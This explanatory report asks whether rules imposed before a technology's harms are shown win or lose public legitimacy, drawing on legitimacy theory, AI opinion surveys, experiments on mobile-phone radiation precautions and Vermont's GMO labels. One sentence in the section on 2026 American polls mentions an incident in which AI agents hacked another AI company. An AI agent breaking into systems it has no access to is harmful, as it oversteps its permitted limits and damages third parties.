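# Whether regulating a technology before harms materialize wins or loses public legitimacy

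## What counts as an early rule, and what is public legitimacy?

Early regulation means writing binding rules for a technology before anyone has shown that it causes the harm the rules target. Most regulation comes after the harm has been shown. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, gives the example of cars, which manufacturers put on the road by the millions before governments required anyone to reduce their pollution. But governments do sometimes act first. In the early 1970s, when biologists were starting to combine DNA from different organisms, their work came under a moratorium, or temporary ban, while experts considered whether an altered organism might escape and spread. In 1999 the European Union banned some of the antibiotics that farmers fed to livestock to speed up growth, because the practice plausibly bred antibiotic resistance in people. That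 ban is arguably one of only five precautionary actions among the 34 case histories behind the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), and most of the others are cases of delay.

An early rule can be based on good toxicology and still seem like meddling to the people who live under it, while a useless one can be widely respected. We therefore need to consider an early rule's wisdom separately from its public legitimacy, which is harder to define.

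### The right to rule

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist Max Weber (1922) observed that people obey out of habit, affection and material advantage, but that even together these motives are not a reliable basis for a system of authority. Normally people also believe that the system is legitimate. That belief can rest on tradition, on devotion to an exceptional leader, or on the legality of a set of rules and the right of officeholders to issue commands under them. Modern regulators depend on legal legitimacy. People owe obedience to the office and only within the scope of its powers, so an agency that exceeds its remit weakens its claim to legitimacy, however good its intentions.

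Weber treated legitimacy as a fact about what people believe, and he left aside whether their rulers deserve it. Research on why people follow the law does the same. *Obeying the Law in America* defines legitimacy as a belief that an authority is entitled to obedience. A single rule has public legitimacy when those subject to it believe that the authority had the right to make it and that it deserves to be followed, even by people who dislike it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf writes in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003) that legitimacy implies a duty to comply with policies that go against a person's own interests or values, even when that person could easily avoid the penalty.

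People mistake several other things for legitimacy. Policy support is the share of people who say they favour a rule. Trust in the regulator is confidence that the agency in charge is competent and honest. Risk perception is how dangerous people believe something is, whatever the measured danger. Compliance is doing what the rule requires.

Suppose a parliament bans a new food colouring for two years so that scientists can study it. One grocer thinks the colouring is harmless, would have voted against the ban and has a low opinion of the food agency, but she clears her shelves because she believes parliament has the right to decide. A second grocer fears the colouring and welcomes the ban, but he believes ministers pushed it through without authority, and he complies because inspectors visit. Only the first grocer regards the ban as legitimate, even though both comply and a pollster would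 count her as an opponent and him as a supporter.

Compliance is more useful to a government when it comes from a sense of obligation than from fear of punishment. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, a review of the psychology of public health law, give the example of drivers who stop talking on the phone when they see a patrol car. Such threats work while someone is watching, but people often go back to their old behaviour afterwards. Threats can also crowd out people's existing willingness to comply, so surveillance creates a need for more surveillance. A government that cannot monitor a widespread behaviour has to rely on people's sense that they ought to obey.

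Scholars define legitimacy differently. Tyler and Mentovich count trust and confidence in legal authorities as one part of it, along with the felt obligation to obey. For new technologies, it helps to separate trust from legitimacy, since a person may trust an agency's scientists and still deny that the agency had the right to act yet. Levi (2019), a political scientist, similarly argues that being trustworthy by objective standards is not enough to make a government legitimate, because people also want acceptable justifications for who holds power and for the policies those people promote.

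Few studies of early rules measure public legitimacy directly. It is far easier to ask people whether they favour a rule or how worried they are, or to count votes afterwards. Many researchers use survey experiments, in which they randomly give respondents different texts or choices and compare the answers. This method is good for establishing cause and effect, but only on whatever the question measured, which is usually support.

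### A rule with no results to show

Some rules hardly need legitimacy. Tyler and Mentovich point out that nobody gains by driving on the wrong side of the road, and that few people object to punishing murderers. Legitimacy matters more when a law restricts something that benefits the person doing it and that most people do not regard as wrong. They argue that such a law is most likely to seem legitimate if the behaviour directly harms others. In their example, the harm that smokers did to themselves never justified bans in public places in the way that second-hand smoke eventually did. This is an interpretation of one history, not a measured effect, but it identifies the difficulty for early rules, which typically restrict something useful before their supporters can point to anyone it has hurt.

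Scharpf argues that legitimacy in modern Western democracies rests on two kinds of trust. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from the belief that decisions respond to what the governed want, through elections and participation. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from the belief that policies effectively solve common problems. He adds that strength in one cannot fully make up for a deficit in the other, and that a policy needs more justification the more important the things it interferes with, such as life, liberty, property or deeply held values.

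An early rule is at a disadvantage on the output side because its burdens are easy to see, while its success means that something does not happen. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. An early rule takes away some of those benefits to protect against those harms.

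An early rule can still have some output legitimacy, because Scharpf's definition concerns trust in institutions that people expect to produce good solutions. If an agency has a long record, some of the trust it has earned can extend to a new rule. Fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined for decades, and an aviation regulator that restricts an unfamiliar kind of aircraft can draw on that record. A regulator set up last year for a technology that barely exists has no such record, so it has to rely on its democratic mandate, the strength of its argument and the quality of its procedure. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, calls this procedural side "throughput", meaning how efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation the process of governing is. Psychologists study a related concept, procedural fairness, which is the sense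 that officials gave people a hearing, treated them with respect, explained the decision and showed no favouritism.

### From speculative to demonstrated harm

A speculative harm is one that people argue a technology could cause but that nobody has observed it causing. A demonstrated harm has occurred, and investigators have credibly traced it to the technology. Many disputes about regulation concern harms between these two extremes.

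The European Environment Agency matches legal standards to a scale of strength of evidence. It puts the criminal courts' "beyond all reasonable doubt" at the top, at 90 to 99 percent. The range from 33 to 65 percent includes the balance of probabilities used in civil courts and the "reasonable grounds for concern" that the European Commission adopted in 2000 as its condition for precaution. Sweden's chemicals law of 1973, which lets the authorities restrict a substance on scientific suspicion of risk alone, falls between 10 and 33 percent. The percentages are rough translations of legal phrases and are unsuitable for calculation, but the standards show that legislators have long accepted weaker evidence for some purposes than for others.

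Harms move up the scale as research accumulates. In the 1950s and 1960s lung cancer from smoking was a likely hazard, and governments could have taken precautions against it. By the 1990s everybody knew about the harm, so acting against it was prevention rather than precaution. A harm low on the scale may still be real, since "no evidence of harm" may only mean that no one has done the research. Some harms are not on the scale at all until they arrive. No one could have written an early rule to stop refrigerant gases from thinning the ozone layer before chemists conceived of the possibility.

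The amount of evidence a rule needs depends partly on what people have to give up. In a 1965 passage that the agency quotes, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill wrote that relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, because little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong. He thought one would need very strong evidence before making people stop smoking or burn a fuel at home that they dislike. Hill was advising scientists and officials, but his advice fits Scharpf's point that heavier interference calls for stronger justification. It suggests that the public may forgive thin evidence if a rule burdens them little, but resent it if the burden is heavy. People can also compare the regulated technology with others similar in use or risk, some of which may have a worse record and no new rule.

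### The case for acting early, and the difficulty

The usual legal ground for early rules is the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protective measures. Its best-known wording, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), covers cost-effective measures by states against environmental degradation where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

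The precautionary principle is weaker than its supporters and critics tend to suggest. The Rio wording removes one excuse for inaction, but it does not oblige a state to ban anything, and it applies only where the threat is serious and the remedy is cost-effective. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, also provides for a review of precautionary measures as the science develops. It allows authorities, case by case, to make a producer prove the absence of danger, although consumers would normally have to prove that the danger exists. Early rules of this sort are meant to be provisional, though the public may not see them that way, and firms that have to prove the absence of danger may find this unfair.

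The argument for regulating early comes from the British scholar David Collingridge, who in 1980 described what others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling reproduce his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). While a technology is young, a society can control it but does not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow because industries and habits have grown up around the technology.

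Collingridge's own answer was to keep decisions correctable. A society should avoid depending entirely on one technology and prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, so that it can reverse a mistake. *Social Control of Technological Risks* offers a different reason for hope. A new technology often causes harm through old dangers, such as smoke from combustion or known toxic materials, which regulators understand well before the first product goes on sale. A rule may then be early for the technology without much uncertainty about the harm. The dilemma is most severe where the mechanism of harm is itself new, or where the outcome depends on how people end up using the invention.

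The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem, as it applies to general-purpose AI, an "evidence dilemma", because the capabilities of AI systems grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Some of those risks have already produced documented harms, and others remain uncertain but could be severe. Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed, as Collingridge would have expected. The report's concern about acting too early, unlike his, is that governments may entrench measures that do not work, since rules can become as hard to remove as technologies.

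### What the public gets to see

Whether a government acts early and whether harm then appears are separate matters, which gives four cases.

| | Harm appears | No harm appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Early rule** | Safeguards that failed. The damage might have been worse without them, but nobody can watch that happen. Example: the Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011. | Restrictions and costs, and then nothing. A rule that worked looks the same as a rule that nobody needed. Example: recombinant DNA research, 1970s. |
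| **No early rule** | Victims, and officials who waited. Demand for a rule now has evidence behind it. Example: smoking. | Ordinary life. People who gave warnings look like alarmists, if anyone remembers them. Example: particle colliders. |

The top right case is the most difficult. After the moratorium on recombinant DNA, research resumed under tighter laboratory safety rules and the feared catastrophe never came. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a possible success but acknowledges that it could equally be called luck. Similarly, a few physicists feared that collisions in new accelerators might destroy the Earth, while others thought the idea absurd. Experts assessed the risk, the machines ran without a moratorium, and no catastrophe followed. To an outside observer, the outcome was the same with a moratorium as without one. If specialists cannot tell good management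 from luck in these cases, voters are unlikely to be able to.

Nuclear power also complicates the table's "Harm appears" column. The same article puts the projected radiation deaths from Fukushima at close to zero, largely because of an aggressive evacuation, which itself killed ill and elderly people. In most countries, strict safeguards have gone along with few deaths from nuclear power, but fear of it has remained widespread, so good results do not reliably reassure people.

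There are two rival expectations about how the public will respond to an early rule. The first is that people will take it as a sign that somebody is in charge. A government that acts before anyone is hurt looks competent and independent of industry, so worry should fall, trust should rise, and people should accept the restrictions even if they doubt the danger. The second is that people will see the rule as arbitrary, because there are no victims to justify it and more dangerous products may still be on sale. The ban also leads people to suspect a danger that most had never thought about, so worry should rise, and those who bear the burden should start to question the government's right to impose it. Both expectations could hold at once, because people frightened by a rule may, for a while, strongly favour it out of that fear.

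## Do people want rules before harm has been shown?

Whether people find an early rule reassuring or arbitrary depends partly on what they wanted beforehand. Most people tell pollsters they want the government to prevent harm from a new technology rather than respond after it occurs. But pollsters rarely ask them to choose between regulating now and waiting for evidence, which is the choice a government faces when it considers an early rule. More often, pollsters ask whether a technology is moving too fast or whether safety matters more than innovation.

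### Acting first or waiting for evidence

Researchers at the University of Maryland have come closest to asking people about that choice directly. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they briefed 1,202 adults and showed them arguments on both sides before asking for their verdict. The briefing explained that a government can wait until a product has harmed consumers before acting, or it can intervene in advance, as it does when it makes drug companies test new medicines. Respondents then considered a proposal to test any new AI program that would make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, and to bar any program that failed from general use.

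Eighty-three percent found it convincing that the government should not wait for AI to cause harm before acting. But 60 percent also found the opposing argument convincing, that officials should wait for "clear evidence that a problem has occurred". At the end, 79 percent favoured the proposal and 20 percent opposed it.

These figures mean that at least 43 percent of respondents found both arguments convincing. Most of that group must have favoured testing anyway, since only 20 percent of the whole sample opposed it. Many Americans seem to find waiting for evidence reasonable but would still vote against it. Respondents were also less likely to call the argument for waiting "very convincing" (20 percent) than the argument for acting first (39 percent).

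The same researchers asked 3,610 registered voters the same questions in February 2024 for the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Of those voters, 51 percent found the argument for waiting convincing, and just over 80 percent favoured testing. The argument may have become convincing to more people since then without reducing support for testing, but the 2025 sample included adults who were not registered to vote, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable.

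Neither survey cleanly tests attitudes to speculative harm. The briefing left long-term and hypothetical dangers for later questions and told respondents that some AI programs had already given out false information or treated some groups unfairly. One argument for testing described how a program that state governments used to detect benefit fraud wrongly accused thousands of people. In 2025, 47 percent found this argument very convincing, the highest share for any argument on either side. The rule would have come before any harm from programs that did not yet exist, but much of the case for it rested on harm that existing programs had already done.

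The most persuasive argument against testing, which 69 percent found convincing, was that it would give federal bureaucrats too much power over AI programs and let them build in their own political bias. Of the objections, this is the closest to the question of public legitimacy, because it concerns who should have authority over the technology. Many people evidently found it convincing and still favoured the proposal, so their support does not show whether they would think the testing agency had a right to be obeyed.

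### Safety against innovation in seven countries

Evidence from outside the United States comes from a survey experiment on a slightly different choice. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In this conjoint experiment, respondents compared pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random.

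The proposals varied in three features. Each aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. For each of three areas (the workplace, policing and warfare), respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI and then judged three pairs of proposals. They chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Because the features were combined at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one.

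Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about 3 points each. The 12-point gap averages over all pairs, including the roughly 43 percent in which both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, the results imply that respondents chose safety over innovation about 61 percent of the time.

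The ratings were much closer, with safety proposals scoring about 0.2 points higher on the seven-point scale. Proposals with the less popular features still averaged above the midpoint. Most respondents who preferred safety were evidently not hostile to rules that promote innovation.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1 to 7) | Advantage of safety over innovation (percentage points) |
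|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | 22 |
| Germany | 5.3 | 21 |
| United States | 5.4 | 17 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | 14 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | 9 |
| India | 4.8 | 3 |
| China | 5.6 | 1 |

India and China are exceptions. Their gaps favor safety but fall just short of statistical significance in the main analysis, which weights the answers to match each country's population. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries with a large AI sector and a still-developing economy give more weight to growth.

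Chinese respondents also agreed more strongly than those in any other country that AI requires regulation. This may partly reflect how they tend to answer surveys, since they rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Even so, support for regulation isn't necessarily support for precaution, because people who say AI needs rules may have in mind rules that help the industry grow.

The preference for safety was stronger among people who considered the consequences of AI unpredictable than among those who considered them predictable. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as a risk to society or expected it to affect them badly. The result for unpredictability fits the precautionary principle, since uncertainty seems to make people favour protection. But the researchers could not randomly assign people a sense of unpredictability, so a general wariness of technology might explain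 both that sense and the preference for safety. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) report in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* that American adults' level of worry about AI is associated with whether they hold to the precautionary principle or favour unrestricted innovation.

Across the seven countries, people who found AI unpredictable were, if anything, slightly less likely to agree that it requires regulation, although the correlation was very weak (-0.07). Uncertainty appears to affect what people want rules to achieve more than whether they want rules.

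Every proposal in the experiment was a regulation, so respondents could not choose to wait, and they weren't told whether the harm had already happened. The 12-point gap therefore concerns the purpose of rules and doesn't show when people want them. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust and comply with rules that match public preferences. That is plausible, but they measured only the preferences.

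### A technology few people have met

AI was already part of daily life when these surveys took place. Surveys about human enhancement technologies, meaning implants or gene editing that improve the body or mind, can test what people want at an earlier stage. For *Human Enhancement Technologies* (2026), Immordino, Macis and colleagues surveyed 5,556 American adults in October 2025. About 35 percent had never heard of such technologies, and another 36 percent had heard of them but did not know much.

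Each person read about one technology, whose features the researchers varied at random. It could make skin look younger, protect against respiratory infections, or sharpen memory and concentration. It was an implant, a genetic change that would pass to the person's children, or a genetic change that would not. It either restored normal abilities or raised them above normal. The chance of side effects was always 1 in 100, but the effects were either mild and temporary or severe and lasting. Respondents marked their preferred policy on a scale from 0 (legal with no regulation) to 10 (a total ban).

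About 44 percent chose strict regulation, under which the technology would be legal but subject to tight controls such as clinical trials and ethical oversight. Another 32 percent chose moderate regulation. Only 6 percent wanted a ban, and 3 percent wanted no regulation.

People's preferences for themselves did not match their preferences for the law. About 53 percent said they would adopt the technology they had read about, yet most of these people favoured strict regulation. Among those who read about health or mental performance, 28 percent said they would refuse the technology whatever the benefit, but most people who refused did not want to ban it for others. A ban on a new technology may therefore offend even some people who would never use it.

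When the side effects were severe and lasting, respondents' preferred level of regulation rose by a surprisingly small 0.2 points on the scale. Many may have assumed that any new medical technology should be available under supervision, as new drugs are, and then adjusted only slightly for the details. If so, an early rule has an advantage when it resembles a system people already know, and the strong support for testing AI programs "like drugs" may partly come from that comparison.

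Technologies that improve memory and concentration were the exception. They raised more ethical concern than any other kind, but respondents wanted them regulated about one point less strictly than cosmetic ones. Immordino and colleagues interpret the concern as one about fairness and access, since respondents also leaned towards subsidising these technologies. Usefulness alone does not explain the leniency, because more people wanted the health technologies, yet respondents favoured slightly stricter rules for them. People who worry about a technology do not always want safety rules for it, since such rules would do little for those who mainly fear that only the rich will benefit.

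This experiment has two weaknesses as a test of early regulation. Respondents knew the exact odds of harm, which regulators of a new technology usually do not. They also did not learn how much strict regulation would delay the technology or raise prices.

### American polls on AI in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Americans were being polled about AI after several well-publicised incidents, including a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. These polls therefore concern a technology with some demonstrated harms and much larger speculative ones.

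In a Quinnipiac University survey of 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, a large majority favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if this slowed development (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). Eighty-one percent put safety ahead of innovation, and nearly eight in ten favoured slowing or stopping AI development to understand the risks better.

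The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked about the pace of AI but did not mention rules. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. Neither Quinnipiac nor AP-NORC campaigns on AI.

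The most specific figures on testing before release come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026). In its national survey of 2,509 adults in February, 78 percent favoured requiring new AI programs to pass a government test before they make critical decisions, and 80 percent favoured a federal agency whose tasks would include trying to anticipate problems. In surveys of 19,564 adults in competitive states and congressional districts in May and June, support for the test ranged from 71 to 85 percent. The organisers do not advocate policies, but they recruited respondents from opt-in online panels, and response rates were below 10 percent.

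National support for such tests has stayed between 78 and 81 percent since early 2024, while AI has changed a great deal. The public may have a settled view. Or people may be responding to the general idea of a safety test, which has not changed, and know little about what a test of current AI would involve.

Other polls come from organisations with a stake in the result. The Future of Life Institute, for example, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64 percent of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and that 73 percent wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The pause is a demanding form of precaution because it places the whole burden of proof on developers.

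*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of the 1,502 registered voters surveyed said AI was moving too fast. Alex Bores, a politician who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in New York and became a target of the AI industry, commissioned the poll for an organisation he launched in September 2026. The share was well below the 64 percent in the AP-NORC poll, so a campaigning sponsor does not always get the most alarming result, but sponsors do choose the questions and decide what to publish.

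### Why high support can mislead

Many respondents agree with almost anything that sounds sensible. In the 2025 Maryland survey, majorities found each of the ten arguments convincing, five for testing AI and five against it. In the seven-country experiment, average ratings were favourable both for rules written by governments and for rules written by technology firms. High support for one mild protection is not very informative when a rival proposal might have received nearly as much.

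Pollsters also tend to leave out tradeoffs. AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of various goals separately, without making them choose between them. About eight in ten rated human control of AI as extremely or very important, while about half said the same of promoting innovation. Quinnipiac did mention a downside, slower development, but 53 percent of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and they may hardly see slower development as a downside. A question involving competition with China would have been harder. Sixty-nine percent agreed that staying ahead of China is important, and, as Claims Journal notes, it is unclear how they would rank that against safety.

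In the Bores poll, AI came last of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. A person can sincerely favour a rule in a survey and never think of it again. Such support gives politicians permission to act, but it may not survive a well-funded campaign against the rule, and it offers little protection to an agency that makes an unpopular decision.

Support for regulation in general may also weaken once people face a particular rule. In the 2025 Maryland survey, 79 percent favoured mandatory testing, but only 70 percent rated the proposal above "just tolerable" on a scale from 0 to 10. Some supporters were evidently lukewarm before the rule had placed any burden on them.

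In Germany, support for legal requirements for AI was strongly associated with people's opinions of the specific rules proposed, as well as with their politics. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Interviewers asked whether there should be legal requirements for AI, and whether the EU's plan was appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. The analysis cannot establish which opinion came first. In their review of earlier research, Cremaschi and colleagues add that some people support legal limits in principle but consider the actual efforts either inadequate or excessive. A pollster who asks only about the principle will count both groups as supporters, although they would react in opposite ways if the government tightened the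 rule.

The figures are least informative about how people view the authority making the rules. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion surveys, reports public support for AI governance but often only low to moderate trust. In the seven-country experiment, people's trust in their government did not predict whether they thought AI required regulation. Steven Kull, who directs the Program for Public Consultation, concluded from its 2025 survey that Americans are wary of government regulation but even more wary of unconstrained AI development. If he is right, part of the support for early rules comes from distrust of the companies, and it could fade if people came to distrust the regulator as much.

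## Does a precautionary rule calm people or alarm them?

Governments often adopt precautionary rules partly to calm a worried public, hoping that people who trust officials more will worry less. But a rule may instead alarm people, because few can judge the danger for themselves and the rest may infer that officials would not restrict something harmless.

Most experiments on this question concern radio waves from mobile phones and phone masts, whose harm is speculative. Christoph Böhmert explains in his doctoral thesis, *The Public's Reactions to Precaution* (2018), that most health authorities see no convincing evidence of harm. Some uncertainty remains, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified radio waves from phones as possibly carcinogenic. In 20 of the 35 countries that a Dutch institute examined, health authorities advise people on how to reduce their exposure.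 A few governments, including Switzerland's, have gone further and set stricter limits for masts near places such as schools.

### What people infer from a precaution

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, reported what they believed were the first experiments on the question. In October 2003 they gave 246 students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria short texts about the debate over the risks of "electrosmog", a popular and rather ominous word for electromagnetic fields. Everyone read that an international radiation commission considered the existing exposure limits adequate. A control group read about no precautions, and each of the other groups read about one: the commission's recommendation to keep exposure as low as possible, a demand by many local communities to keep masts away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland's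 tenfold tightening of the limits in places where people spend long periods.

Participants then rated how threatened they felt by electrosmog, from 1 to 7. Those who had read about a precaution felt more threatened than the control group. It hardly mattered which precaution they had read about, although the difference for the commission's recommendation narrowly missed statistical significance. Beforehand, the groups had given similar ratings to other risks such as nuclear power and smoking, so the difference probably came from the texts.

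Some participants also read that scientists were substantially uncertain whether the current protection was sufficient. This made no difference to how threatened they felt, although scientific uncertainty is the reason for taking precautions. Wiedemann and Schütz suggest that the extra sentence may have been too weak to matter. It is also possible that people pay more attention to what officials do than to the state of the science.

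A second experiment, with 84 people in March 2004, tested public consultation as the precaution. Some participants read that many local authorities wanted residents to have a say in where masts go. This did not significantly increase their worry, but it reduced their trust that the public's health was protected. The result counts against the expectation that consultation reassures people, though the sample was small and participants only read about consultation rather than taking part in it.

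Only one of the four precautions in these experiments, the Swiss limits, was a binding rule, so the results are more about official caution in general than about regulation itself.

Later experiments found the same rise in worry, but not everywhere. Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006), in *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, tested 639 people at two universities in German- and French-speaking Switzerland. Worry rose again, and trust did not improve. Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013), in *When precaution creates misunderstandings*, ran an experiment in nine countries, varying the kind of precaution, how the text framed it, and whether people rated phones or masts first. Worry rose in only some countries, and the effects were weaker than before, but the researchers found no sign that precautions calm people.

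### A small effect, and not on everyone

Boehmert, Freudenstein and Wiedemann (2019), in *A systematic review of health risk communication about EMFs from wireless technologies*, combined the experiments in a meta-analysis. Reading about precautions raised worry about phones by 0.16 standard deviations and worry about masts by 0.17. These effects are small. A randomly chosen person who had read about precautions would be more worried than a randomly chosen reader of a text without them roughly 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

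An average this small may include opposite reactions. Böhmert describes a survey in which Barnett and colleagues asked British people about a leaflet on mobile phones that the Department of Health had issued in 2000. For each precaution, 40 to 50 percent said it increased their concern, but 20 to 30 percent said it reduced it. Self-reported changes are weaker evidence than an experiment. Fewer than a third recognised the recommendations, so a real precaution may do little to worry or reassure most people because they never notice it.

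Boehmert, Wiedemann and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Precautionary Messages about Electromagnetic Fields from Mobile Phones*, examined which people react to such messages. Among 298 university students, the effect depended on gender and on trait anxiety, a person's general tendency to be anxious. In his thesis, Böhmert concludes that precautions mainly raise worry among people who are not usually anxious. This fits the idea that a precaution acts as a warning signal, since it may be news to people who are usually calm but not to those who already suspected a danger.

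People can perceive more risk without feeling more afraid. The students who read about precautions did not feel more anxious at that moment than the others. In another experiment, Boehmert, Verrender and colleagues sat 137 people in front of a fake Wi-Fi antenna and asked about symptoms that people sometimes report near such devices (*Does precautionary information about electromagnetic fields trigger nocebo responses?*, 2018). Those who had first read official advice on limiting Wi-Fi exposure reported no more symptoms than those who had not.

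One explanation for the rise in worry is that officials contradict themselves by stating that the limits are safe and then recommending caution anyway. British participants in earlier focus groups noticed this, and one remarked, "I'm sure they know more than they're letting on". Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft (2016), in *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?*, tried to remove the contradiction. They randomly assigned 1,717 Australians, recruited to resemble the general population, to read different texts or none at all. Telling participants that the advice was only for people who wanted to reduce their exposure made no difference to their worry. Participants who read an explanation of how well the precautions worked rated using a phone *without* precautions as more dangerous.

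The Australian experiment also failed to reproduce the original effect. People who read the advice were no more worried than people who read only that the limits were safe. Boehmert and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that most earlier studies used students and that their own question was about talking on the phone rather than phones in general.

### Advice about 5G

Two more recent experiments, both run in Germany and Greece in spring 2024, examined advice about phones after the arrival of 5G mobile networks. The first, *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025), assigned 727 Germans and 721 Greeks to read either basic information from a fictional radiation agency or the same information with six tips, such as keeping calls short. Participants reported how worried they felt and how dangerous they thought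 phones would be with and without precautions.

Only one of these measures rose, and only in Germany, where the rating of danger without precautions went from 3.2 to 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Such a rise is nearly unavoidable with this advice, since people told to keep calls short will reasonably conclude that long calls are riskier. People who read the tips also felt more able to reduce their own exposure.

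In a larger study of 2,169 people, *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026) added a third group, which read both the tips and an explanation of how precaution differs from preventing a known harm. Only this group reported significantly more general worry than people who read the basic text (3.6 against 3.3). The researchers suggest that people may have taken the length of the text as a sign that the problem was serious, or may simply have thought about it more.

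In both experiments, people who read the tips rated the information as more consistent than people who did not. This makes it less likely that a perceived contradiction explains why precautions sometimes cause worry.

| Experiment | Participants | Precaution in the text | Worry | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedemann and Schütz, first | 246 at an Austrian university | Recommendation, local demand or stricter limits | Rose | No measure |
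| Wiedemann and Schütz, second | 84 at the same university | Residents' say over masts | No significant change | Fell |
| Wiedemann and colleagues, 2006 | 639 at two Swiss universities | Measures by authorities | Rose | No significant change |
| Wiedemann and colleagues, 2013 | Samples in nine countries | Several kinds | Rose in some countries | No result reported |
| Boehmert and colleagues, 2016 | 1,717 Australians | Personal advice | No change | No result reported |
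| Boehmert and colleagues, 2017 | 298 students | Precautionary text | Depended on anxiety and gender | Effect in part of the sample |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, 2025 | 1,448 Germans and Greeks | Personal advice | One of three measures rose, in Germany | No fall |
| Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues, 2026 | 2,169 Germans and Greeks | Personal advice | One of three measures rose; all three with the longer explanation | No change |

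### Labels in Vermont

The best evidence that a rule can calm people comes from Vermont, the only American state where mandatory labels on genetically engineered food have taken effect. Packages had to carry a statement such as "produced using genetic engineering". According to Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food*, the requirement lasted only 27 days, from 1 July 2016 until a federal law replaced it, but many labels stayed on packages for months. Scientists widely regard such food as safe to eat, and critics had feared that shoppers would take the label as a warning.

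Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, found the opposite. They combined telephone surveys of Vermonters with online surveys of people in the rest of the country, 7,871 responses in all. Three rounds preceded the labels (March 2014, 2015 and 2016) and two followed (November 2016 and March 2017).

Comparing only Vermont before and after would mix the effect of the labels with other influences on opinion, such as national news. Kolodinsky and Lusk therefore used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in Vermont and subtracts the change in places without the rule. The averages below are on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more opposition or concern.

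| | Before labels | After labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 3.854 | 3.617 | −0.237 |
| Rest of the United States | 3.229 | 3.273 | +0.044 |
| Gap | 0.625 | 0.344 | −0.281 |

Opposition in Vermont fell by 0.237 while concern elsewhere rose by 0.044, so Vermont's score fell by 0.281 relative to the rest of the country. That relative drop is about 8 percent of Vermont's score after the labels appeared.

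The published figure of 19 percent comes from a model that also adjusts for people's characteristics and lets Vermont and the rest of the country follow separate trends. Because Vermonters' opposition had been rising before the labels, this model attributes a larger fall to the labels, 0.594 points. That is 19 percent of 3.077, the model's estimate of Vermont's score after the labels. The percentage describes the fall in the score, not the share of opponents who changed their minds.

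The main weakness is that the two surveys asked different questions. Vermonters said whether they supported or opposed the use of genetically modified organisms in the food supply. People elsewhere said how concerned they were that genetically modified food would be a health hazard in their diet over the next two weeks. If the difference in wording always shifts the scores by the same amount, the subtraction removes it. But opposition and concern can change separately. A shopper who can now avoid engineered food may stop opposing it without thinking it any safer. So the study shows that opposition fell in Vermont, but not whether Vermonters worried less.

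The result also depends heavily on which surveys one compares. The gap between Vermont and the rest of the country was 0.55 in March 2014 and 0.44 a year later. It jumped to 0.85 in March 2016, just before the labels, then dropped to 0.11 that November. By March 2017 it was back at 0.53. The labels may have had a real effect that faded as they disappeared from packages, but part of the fall may be a return from an unusually high score.

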